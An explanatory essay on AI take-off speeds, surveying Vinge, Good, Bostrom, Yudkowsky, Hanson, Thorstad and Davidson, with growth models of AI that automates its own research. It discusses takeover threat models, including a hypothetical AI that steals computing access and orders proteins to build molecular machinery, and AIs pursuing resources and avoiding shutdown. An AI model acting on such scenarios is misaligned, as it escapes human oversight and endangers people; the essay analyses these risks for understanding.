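# Hard take-off, slow take-off and the "serving hand": how AI could change the world without an intelligence explosion

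## What "take-off" means and which dangers are at issue

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), "take-off" means the rise of machines from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. Most of the debate is about its speed. A hard (or fast) take-off would take minutes to months, too little time for society to respond. A slow (or soft) take-off would take years, and AI would have large effects on the world well before any superhuman machine existed.

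The British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross expected AI to keep improving without either a hard or a slow take-off. *Three arguments against the singularity* (Stross, June 2011) forecast "increasingly solicitous machines" that sense what people need and respond to it, without any exponential outburst. They would have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

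Stross rejected the slow take-off more for its predicted outcome, the commanding brain, than for its pace. People who pay to develop a machine want useful work from it and have little reason to give it motivations of its own, so Stross argued that nobody would build such a brain, quickly or slowly. This was a guess about likelihood, and Stross admitted having no proof against a hard take-off. The serving hand view is the expectation that AI will spread as responsive machinery, without goals of its own and without an exponential outburst. Machines that get steadily better at serving people look a lot like a slow take-off, and whether the two really differ depends on what "take-off" means. People use the word for much more than speed.

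### The Singularity and the intelligence explosion

Stross was answering Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date largely on the steady progress of computer hardware. The superhuman intelligence might be a computer that "wakes up", a large network together with its users, a person closely linked to a computer, or a biologically improved human.

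Vinge called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would fail there. The word now generally means a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast or too strange for people to foresee or control. Vinge expected such a point by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran the same experiments at much higher speed would outpace people by a comparable margin, and they could work on designing better machines.

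The British mathematician I. J. Good set out that last step in the 1960s. He imagined a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vinge did not believe this condition would hold, and said such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

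An intelligence explosion is one mechanism for a take-off, but a take-off could also happen without one if human researchers kept making all the improvements themselves. The self-improvement loop could also start and then gradually stop. Vinge sketched a future in which the Singularity never comes. In it, designers fail to automate their increasingly complex work, hardware stops improving, and people are left with very powerful machines that never develop a mind. Vinge thought this would look like a golden age and would also be an end of progress. Stross's forecast also involves no machine mind, but it does not require progress to stop.

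By 2026 prominent people in the industry were saying that the singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The article defines the term as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the same at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok, in a lecture published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). Clark quoted Vinge but described something milder, a drastic increase in the pace of science and technology that makes it hard for humans to keep up. His evidence fits that description: AI systems had contributed core insights to open problems in mathematics, picked out drug candidates and operated laboratory equipment.

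One can accept all of that evidence and still doubt that the human era is about to end. Both speakers help to lead companies that sell AI, which is a reason to judge the evidence rather than the announcement. People were already using the term loosely before 2026. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, starts by observing that people understand the term in a variety of ways.

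### Hard and slow, by different clocks

The best-known definitions of take-off speed come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom measures take-off from the point when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence to the point when a machine is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, reports that his fast take-off lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months to years, and his slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as effort divided by difficulty. He thought a fast or moderate take-off likely and did not rule out a slow one.

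The bands matter because the speed of a take-off limits how anyone can respond. If it happens in an afternoon, no legislature has time to pass a law. Over several months, a government might at least restrict the use of a system, if it knew the system existed, and over decades it could overhaul its schools and tax system.

Other writers divide fast from slow take-off differently. For Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a fast take-off might take months, weeks or days, and a slow one years or decades. They would therefore call a three-year take-off slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Current usage is mostly closer to theirs. They also allow a different end point, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. A machine could reach Bostrom's end point long before the economy reached that one.

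Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines take-off by how quickly economic output doubles, not by how long a machine takes to improve. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare the two definitions in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They warn that the two can diverge if ability rises quickly inside laboratories before anyone deploys the systems. They add that even Christiano's slow take-off would be extremely rapid by historical standards. Two forecasters may therefore expect the same events and still disagree about whether to call them slow.

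None of these definitions covers when the rise begins. An early start does not imply a fast take-off, though the two are easy to confuse. Human-level AI could arrive next year and then take a decade to become far superhuman.

### Five questions under one word

Arguments about take-off usually involve several of the following questions at once, and answering one does not answer the others: how fast capability rises, whether it rises in jumps, whether it rises in one project or across the whole economy, whether the systems have goals of their own, and how soon the capability reaches daily use.

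Speed is the easiest to quantify, though only by proxy. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Sarma and colleagues report that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and it has grown faster since. This trend covers only the kinds of task that evaluators can set and score, and doesn't show how far a given model is from human ability in general.

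Jumps are separate from speed, because a smooth rise can be very fast and a jerky one can be slow overall. Whether progress seems to jump also depends partly on how it is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its success rate on each step climbs evenly from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, its success rate on the whole task goes from 0.1 to about 3 to 35 percent. Someone who records only finished tasks sees almost nothing and then a leap. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found this kind of effect in language models. Abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly turned out to improve gradually when researchers scored the probabilities that a model gave to answers, and not just whether it passed. The leap may still matter to anyone who needs finished tasks, but it isn't good evidence that something abrupt happened inside the model.

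Take-off scenarios also differ in who rises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, described a single project whose abilities rapidly outpace the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could quickly match the capacity of everyone else. They disagree about whether one actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Faster growth turns the same head start into a larger lead. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival is about 1.4 times as capable; if the measure doubles every month, it is 64 times as capable. But even in a very fast take-off, nobody dominates if several laboratories rise within days of one another or copy each other's work.

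Stross disagrees with Vinge about whether the systems have goals. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing its own actions. An AI service uses bounded time and resources to deliver a bounded result for a given task, such as translating a text or reading a scan. An agent need not be rebellious, since its goal may be the one that the user typed in. The important property is alignment, the match between what an AI system tries to do and what people want it to do. High ability does not by itself turn a service into an agent. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system might do most economically valuable work at human level and still lack the autonomous pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns.

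Vinge had an answer to this before Stross wrote. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines. If so, Stross's customers would be content with serving hands only until a rival bought something stronger. This argument depends on what buyers want and what they lose through restraint, and very little on the speed of the take-off.

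The last concept is diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use after its invention. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that developed it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American manufacturers adopted electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These figures measure different things, since signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory around electric motors.

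AI capabilities can grow much faster than their effects on the wider world, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in January a company has a model about as good at AI research as its own staff, and it sets thousands of copies to work on a successor. By July the successor is better than every human specialist in mathematics, programming and drug design, but the company keeps it in-house because it is worried about theft and still running safety tests. Outside the company little has changed, apart from some extra spending on data centres that shows up in the year's growth figures. The new drug candidates need years of trials in patients. A cheaper battery needs a factory, and the factory needs a grid connection. Hospitals keep using the software they bought two years ago, because a licensed doctor has to sign for every decision.

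A moderate take-off has just happened on Bostrom's timescale, but none has happened yet by the economic measure. The trials, the factory and the signature are bottlenecks, steps that cannot be sped up and so limit the overall pace. How much they would slow deployment is disputed, since a very capable system might help with its own deployment and get round some of them. Meanwhile, the company knows about the gain in capability, but its government may not. According to Sarma and colleagues, some people find this combination of fast technical progress and slow economic change especially worrying because outsiders would see little of the gain until the company decided to deploy the system. The opposite combination is also possible, since firms could adopt a series of modest improvements so quickly that the economy changes a great deal without a dramatic rise in capability in any laboratory.

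### Four dangers

Writers on the Singularity tend to have one or more of four dangers in mind. For any account of how AI will advance, we can ask which of these dangers it makes more likely and under what conditions.

- Loss of control over AI: capable systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and nobody is able to correct or stop them. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and counted human extinction among the possible results.
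- Seizure of power by a few: a company, a government or a small group uses AI to dominate everyone else. Vinge noticed a minor version of this in software for running meetings, which in politics would simply enforce the power of whoever makes the rules.
- People losing their economic and political role: machines take over the work, and those in charge stop needing the public as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. When this comes about through many small handovers of work and decisions, with no sudden seizure of power, its name is gradual disempowerment.
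- Change outrunning institutions: new weapons, industries and disputes arrive faster than courts, regulators and parliaments can deal with them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months.

The Forethought paper also argues against the common view that everything depends on alignment, so that humanity either fails at it and loses power for good or succeeds and lets AI solve the remaining problems. The list above supports this argument. Loss of control requires systems that pursue something other than what people want, but a seizure of power does not, and it would be easier with machines that do exactly as they are told. People can lose their economic role to AI services that have no goals at all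 if the services are cheap and widespread, and that could take thirty years. Institutions fall behind whenever change is faster than they can adapt, and change does not have to be very fast to outpace a parliament.

Stross thought that people with serving machines would risk disaster only if they "harbour self-destructive impulses". That is a fair reply to the fear of a machine with its own plans, but a much weaker one to the other three dangers, where people can cause harm by using very capable serving machines to compete with one another, each for sensible reasons.

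## The hard take-off: one system that improves itself

The fear that one machine could get far ahead of everyone else goes back to I. J. Good's argument that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at designing machines. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, published the argument in a single paragraph in 1965 and concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than its predecessor, but none is more than about 21% better than the first.

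An explosion therefore needs gains that don't shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers called this premise the proportionality thesis: when designers become more intelligent by some proportion, the systems they can design become more intelligent by the same proportion. His evidence was that Turing could design a computer, while an average person, whose design ability was only a little lower, could design nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad replies that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. The case may not even be about intelligence, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

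The idea that AI capability would rise suddenly and in a single place comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good's paragraph contains no timetable, and its argument doesn't require one machine to outpace all the others.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this idea in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a hard take-off. Yudkowsky also argued his side in a technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Its central question is how much an AI gains by using its improvements to improve itself further.

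Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. The key number for a reactor is *k*, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi ran the reactor at 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how much can depend on a small difference in the return and on how soon it arrives, not to claim that AI resembles uranium.

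For AI, Yudkowsky expects the return to be high and quick. One reason is human evolution: getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in thinking may not need exponentially more work. Another is that people have built up agriculture, science and computing with brains they could not redesign. An AI could put its gains back into the thing that does the thinking. It could rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In Yudkowsky's scenario it then works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories that take orders by email, and uses them to build molecular machinery. (Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the protein-structure problem in 2020. It was a specialised program and did not improve itself,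 so this particular ability turned out not to need a take-off.)

Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to back such a plan. He imagined a company called UberTool, which picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and enters the market only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

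Yudkowsky replied that the important factor is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor saves a programmer some time, but the programmer's brain stays the same. Hanson did not see why AIs would build up advantages any faster than human teams with tools. Engelbart's case is good evidence about improvement loops that need people at every step, but much weaker evidence about a loop that no longer needs them. In 2008 nobody had a loop of that second kind to examine.

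In a separate argument about who gains, Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, or a resource that is easy to grab and defend. The gap narrows when firms need inputs from one another, copy leaked information about one another's work and share technical standards. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, while farming and industry spread far more evenly, mainly because information leaked. Hanson expected information about AI to leak too, so that improvements would benefit a whole economy of AI developers together.

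In the 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson described what a local explosion would require. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. A small team with tiny resources would have to find a powerful new design for an AI and keep it secret. The team and its AI would then have to become better than the entire rest of the world at stealing resources or innovating, within days to months. Hanson compared this to the plot of a super-villain comic and gave fifteen reasons to doubt it. Two of them were that the overall architecture of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research and that new proposals were becoming rare.

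That reason is much less convincing now. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It did little for small secret teams, because, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, it gives large gains to developers who train with a lot of computing power and small gains to those who train with little. The design was public, but only rich organisations could get the most out of it. Hanson was right about the lone genius, but the contenders no longer start out tiny. Chan and colleagues report that AI companies are investing a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A project of that size needs to grow less to outweigh everyone else.

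### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument a simple form:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort is needed to gain one more point of intelligence. If a project applies 100 units of effort a month and each point of intelligence takes 20 units, the system gains 5 points a month. At first, people supply nearly all of the effort. At the point Bostrom calls the crossover, the system begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort.

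Bostrom suggested several reasons why recalcitrance might be low at that stage. One missing insight might turn a mediocre system into a very good one, the project could buy more hardware, or the system could quickly absorb a large store of human knowledge such as the Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that more hardware and data would help but sees no reason why they should lead all the way to superintelligence. He thinks the appeal to a single insight does little more than restate the hope. There is also less unused text left than there seemed to be in 2014, because developers have already trained language models on much of the internet.

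A simple model shows what depends on this. Suppose that optimization power grows as some power *a* of intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance as some power *b*. Dividing one by the other gives

dI/dt = c·I^p, where p = a − b.

The constant *c* scales the rate of improvement. As the system becomes more intelligent, it contributes more research, and the remaining improvements get harder (or easier, if *b* is negative). The exponent *p* measures the balance between these two effects. If doubling the system's intelligence doubles its research effort but doubles the research needed for the next point, then *p* is 0 and the system gains the same number of points every month.

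The relative growth rate, meaning growth as a percentage of the current level, is c·I^(p−1). When *p* is below 1, this rate falls as the system improves. When *p* is 1, it stays constant, so growth is exponential. When *p* is above 1, it rises, and the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. In the cases below, every system starts at I = 1 and initially grows at 100% a year.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
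|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 9.9 months | 61 years |
| 1 | the same | 8.3 months | 6.9 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 7.0 months | 23 months, infinite at 24 |
| 2 | half as long | 6 months | just under 12 months, infinite at 12 |

The solution is I = (1 + t/2)² for p = 0.5, with *t* in years, I = e^t for p = 1, and I = 1/(1 − t/2)² for p = 1.5, which has no finite value at t = 2. The four systems are hard to tell apart for the first few months. After two years the slowest has grown fourfold and the exponential one about sevenfold, while the other two are beyond the chart's range.

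Nobody expects intelligence to become infinite. Chan and colleagues, who use the same kind of equation, say that it breaks down in the limit, because people or machines must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. In practice *p* must fall below 1 at some point, and the dispute is about how much a system can improve before then. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that fitted this kind of curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. The curve fitted well at the time, but growth then slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

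A value of *p* above 1 is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a hard take-off. A system with *p* = 1 that doubles every week would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks. A system with *p* = 1.5 that initially grows at 10% a year would take twenty years to explode, and most of those years would be uneventful. The exponent describes whether growth speeds up, but whether anyone has time to react also depends on *c*.

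Bostrom's own illustration uses a high exponent, *p* = 2. He assumes that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so each improvement makes the next one easier. Thorstad reports that in this model intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. These figures follow if human designers also keep working at a constant rate and contribute as much as the system does at the start.

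The argument depends mostly on the assumption about recalcitrance, which Bostrom defended with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every two years. If the capacity of AI systems had been doubling every 18 months under constant effort, recalcitrance must have been falling. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, since sustaining Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteen-fold increase in research, and that computers with millions of times as many transistors did not become millions of times as intelligent. This criticism seems right to me for *p* = 2, but an explosion only requires *p* to stay above 1. Chan and colleagues' central estimates for AI software imply a *p* of about 1.39 once AI does all the research, with wide margins of error.

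### Does research get too hard?

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, a post on Stross's blog, the science-fiction novelist Ramez Naam argued that *p* is too low for a take-off. He pointed to computational chemistry, where many problems are still hard even though the price of computing has fallen a trillionfold. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a problem twice the size. If designing minds is like that, Naam reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could add only 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, so all the successors together would add no more than one doubling.

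The ceiling in this example arises because each generation gets the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If work accumulates instead, each machine only has to do the work of getting from the present level to the next. Difficulty that grows with the square of intelligence then gives p = 0, so intelligence rises by the same amount every year without a ceiling, although the percentage gains keep falling. That is still not a take-off, so Naam's conclusion holds. Under the same assumption, difficulty that grows in proportion to intelligence gives p = 1, which fits Naam's remark that a take-off needs a problem that scales linearly or very nearly so.

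Naam adds that companies are already self-improving entities with more than human intelligence. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. Processor performance has doubled steadily as a result, without runaway improvement. The first machine cleverer than a person would also be less capable than the tens or hundreds of thousands of people whose work went into it, combined, so Naam expects that employers would simply want to hire it.

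William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, agreed with Naam that a hard take-off was unlikely and gave a further reason. Suppose the first human-level AI wants to test 1,000 ideas for improving itself, and each takes 12 hours to train and check. Testing them one after another would take 1.4 years for a single round of improvement, and an AI that fills 10,000 computers can't easily run many tests at once. But Hertling disagreed with Naam about what happens next, because software can be copied. Perhaps a few thousand people play chess at a very high level, but millions of computers can run a program that beats all of them. If computing power kept doubling every 18 months, an AI that needed 10,000 computers would need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. Billions of dollars' worth of ordinary hardware could then run a population of such AIs, thinking faster than people do. Hertling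 thought this alone could put the future beyond human control, even if no AI ever redesigned itself rapidly.

The copying argument has become stronger. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. If they are right, there would be no twenty-year wait, and Naam's picture of a lone machine with job offers is wrong. Hertling's arithmetic about slow experiments still applies, however, because a million researchers sharing one set of computers may spend much of their time waiting to use them.

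Thorstad has the broadest evidence that research gets harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with machines does not add new easy discoveries.

This shows that recalcitrance rises, but an explosion can still happen if effort rises faster. Moore's law is a useful test because Thorstad relies on it. The research effort behind it grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while doubling every two years multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If a computer's value as a chip researcher had grown only as fast as the fifth root of its transistor count, computers could have supplied that extra effort themselves. They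 couldn't, because for most of that time no computer could work as a researcher.

His case therefore depends more on two of his other objections. The first is that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole becomes only ten times faster. In AI research the bottleneck might be long training runs or the supply of chips, and researchers would have to measure how large it is. The second objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Thorstad cites work on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

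Whether growth is linear depends on the scale, though. In chess's Elo ratings, every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Thorstad invited defenders of the explosion to produce a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and the time horizon has since done so. Chan and colleagues report that it has doubled about every three months since 2024. That trend needed rapidly growing budgets, so it doesn't prove that machines can keep it going alone. But it does show that the answer to this objection depends on the unit, and nobody has a natural unit of intelligence.

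Hanson had made fun of that gap in June 2011, in a blog post called "The Betterness Explosion". He imagined someone who discovers the secret of making things better in general, uses it to become better, including at making things better, and soon overtakes the world. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because there is no general secret of betterness, only a vast number of separate ways to improve particular things. Hanson suspected that "intelligence" in Good's argument was just betterness for mental tasks.

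One can answer Hanson by giving up the general term. The loop needs only a machine that is better at AI research, not one that is better at everything, and people can measure the outputs of AI research. Even so, Chan and colleagues admit they don't know how their single number for software quality should weigh cheaper systems against more capable ones. And if *I* means skill at AI research, an explosion in *I* does not by itself produce a machine that can outwit governments.

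### What AI researchers have thought

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and asked 299 of them about this argument. The question described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022.

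Respondents were more cautious about speed when answering related questions. Asked to imagine that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they gave a median 20% chance of explosive progress within two years of that point and 80% within thirty years. The median chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within two years was 10%. Only 15% of the people contacted took part in the survey, and the researchers who ran it warn that expertise in AI is not expertise in forecasting. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast for the date of human-level AI moved thirteen years closer while their view of the explosion argument did not change, which suggests that they treated the two as separate questions.

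I know of no later repeat of that survey, and the closest thing to one is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews. People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

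These proportions can't be compared with the survey's percentages. The interviewers invited 182 people, choosing many for having written about the subject and finding others through personal contacts. The reasons people gave are more informative, and help explain why each group leans the way it does. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another turn out false. Academics described a profession in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot, and some participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

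### From an explosion to a catastrophe

In the argument that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, runaway self-improvement would give a single project a decisive strategic advantage and put its AI in a position to impose its will on humanity. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a wide range of goals would give an AI reasons to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off.

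An intelligence explosion would end in loss of control only if several conditions held together. Skill at AI research must carry over into skill at acting on the world, through hacking, persuasion, money or engineering. The system must be an agent whose goals differ from what people want. People must fail to notice in time or be unable to stop it, and no other system of similar strength must be able to stop it either. Faster growth makes some of these conditions more likely. Chan and colleagues point out that as people do less of the research, they lose the opportunity and the expertise to find faults, and that a misaligned system could corrupt the successors it helps to build. But faster growth does not by itself give a system goals that conflict with people's. An AI that runs the self-improvement loop only because its operators ask it to, and stops when they tell it to, could produce an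 intelligence explosion with no loss of control.

Such an obedient system could still let people seize power if they had a large lead and were willing to use it. Whether a lead grows depends on the exponent p. If two projects improve separately and one starts 10% ahead, the gap shrinks to under 2% in ten years with p = 0.5 and stays at 10% with p = 1. With p = 1.5, the leader is three and a half times as capable as its rival after 1.8 years, and the gap is still widening. The leaks and copying Hanson describes would close the gap, so the leader would also have to keep its methods secret or act before its rival catches up.

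Chan and colleagues suggest that a state in that position could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace, and that rivals who expected this might attack first. They add that a government that automates its main functions needs the cooperation of fewer people.

A sudden rise is not bad in itself because, as Yudkowsky says, whether a very powerful AI is good or bad depends on its goals. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Gopal Sarma (2017) observes that take-off speed describes how fast machines become more intelligent, not how fast the world changes, though the word "explosion" encourages people to picture upheaval. Sarma argues that if the first self-improving systems have the right goals and keep them, a hard take-off would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because highly intelligent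 systems would make changes with more care and insight. In a soft take-off, people would live for years with systems powerful enough to cause upheaval but not yet wise enough to prevent it.

The argument is sound given its premise, but a hard take-off makes the premise difficult to check. Sarma notes that a slow rise may give people a chance to step in if the first systems have design flaws. In a fast one, developers must get the goals right beforehand, while working with systems much weaker than those that will act on them. It also matters who decides which goals are right. A system that carefully carries out one government's wishes might cause very little disorder while ending every other government's independence.

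The obvious precaution, letting only a safe system get that far, has a similar problem, which Hanson raised in a 2012 comment on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. Either every team in the world must agree to build in good values, or the first team to succeed must do so and then stop all the others. Hanson doubted that this was feasible and was wary of the concentration of power that even trying would require.

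## AI that does AI research: how strong is the feedback loop?

Whether the first team to succeed could leave the others behind depends on how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it. Good and Bostrom had to guess at this, but by 2026 people could try to measure it. The leading companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and they publish some figures about the results. Economists already had equations for research in which machines gradually take over work from people, and the argument for an intelligence explosion fits into them fairly easily.

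### Davidson's forecast of 2023

Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used equations of this kind in a report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Both thresholds depend on what AI is able to do, whether or not any employer uses it. Davidson's central estimate was about three years, with AI far beyond human ability less than a year later.

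The model rates every AI system by the computing power used to train it, adjusted for better algorithms. More spending, better chips and better algorithms all raise that figure. Stronger AI then attracts more investment and does more of the research on chips and algorithms, which raises it further. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every task would need about 10,000 times as much adjusted computing power as AI able to do a fifth of them. At tenfold growth a year, closing that gap would take four years, and the feedback loop would shorten that time. The estimate of 10,000 is uncertain. According to a summary of the model on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's range ran from ten to a billion and came from rough comparisons between successive AI models and between human brains.

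The three years is also only the middle of a wide spread. Davidson gave these probabilities, on the condition that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, and warned that they were not robust:

| Interval shorter than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research only | Whole economy, if training needs far less computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | not given | not given |
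| 1 year | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 70% | 90% |

The interval for AI research is longer because it starts sooner. Davidson expected AI to take over a fifth of AI research well before it could do a fifth of everything else.

Most of the speed near the end comes from copying. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a human-level AI can run an enormous number of copies. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, 20,000 good researchers need two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. If later doublings are a hundred times harder, each takes 4 million researcher-years. A company running 100 million AI researchers could do that work in about two weeks (Davidson's figure was about a month), provided that so many researchers can usefully work in parallel.

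The model's dates now look too late. In the median run, investors did not recognise AI's potential until about 2034, and human-level AI arrived around 2043. Davidson could still be right about the speed, but both the date and the speed depend on how much computing power human-level AI needs. If it needs less than Davidson assumed, it comes earlier and the take-off is shorter, as the last column of the table shows. The three-year estimate is best read as a careful forecast from early 2023.

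### When research speeds itself up

Davidson's model includes chip factories and investors, and both are slow. The argument for an explosion depends on the narrower claim that better software alone could keep the loop going with a fixed stock of chips.

Let *S* be the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work a company gets from a fixed number of chips, and let *R* be research effort. A common assumption in the economics of research is

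growth rate of S = c · R^λ · S^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It equals 1 if twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as the company can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software gives the company more AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*:

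growth rate of S = c · S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. (This is Bostrom's equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β.)

If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, then r is 1.25, and each doubling of *S* raises the growth rate by about 15%, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If β is instead 1.25, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, software becomes a thousand times better after 5.8 years in the first case and after almost 25 years in the second.

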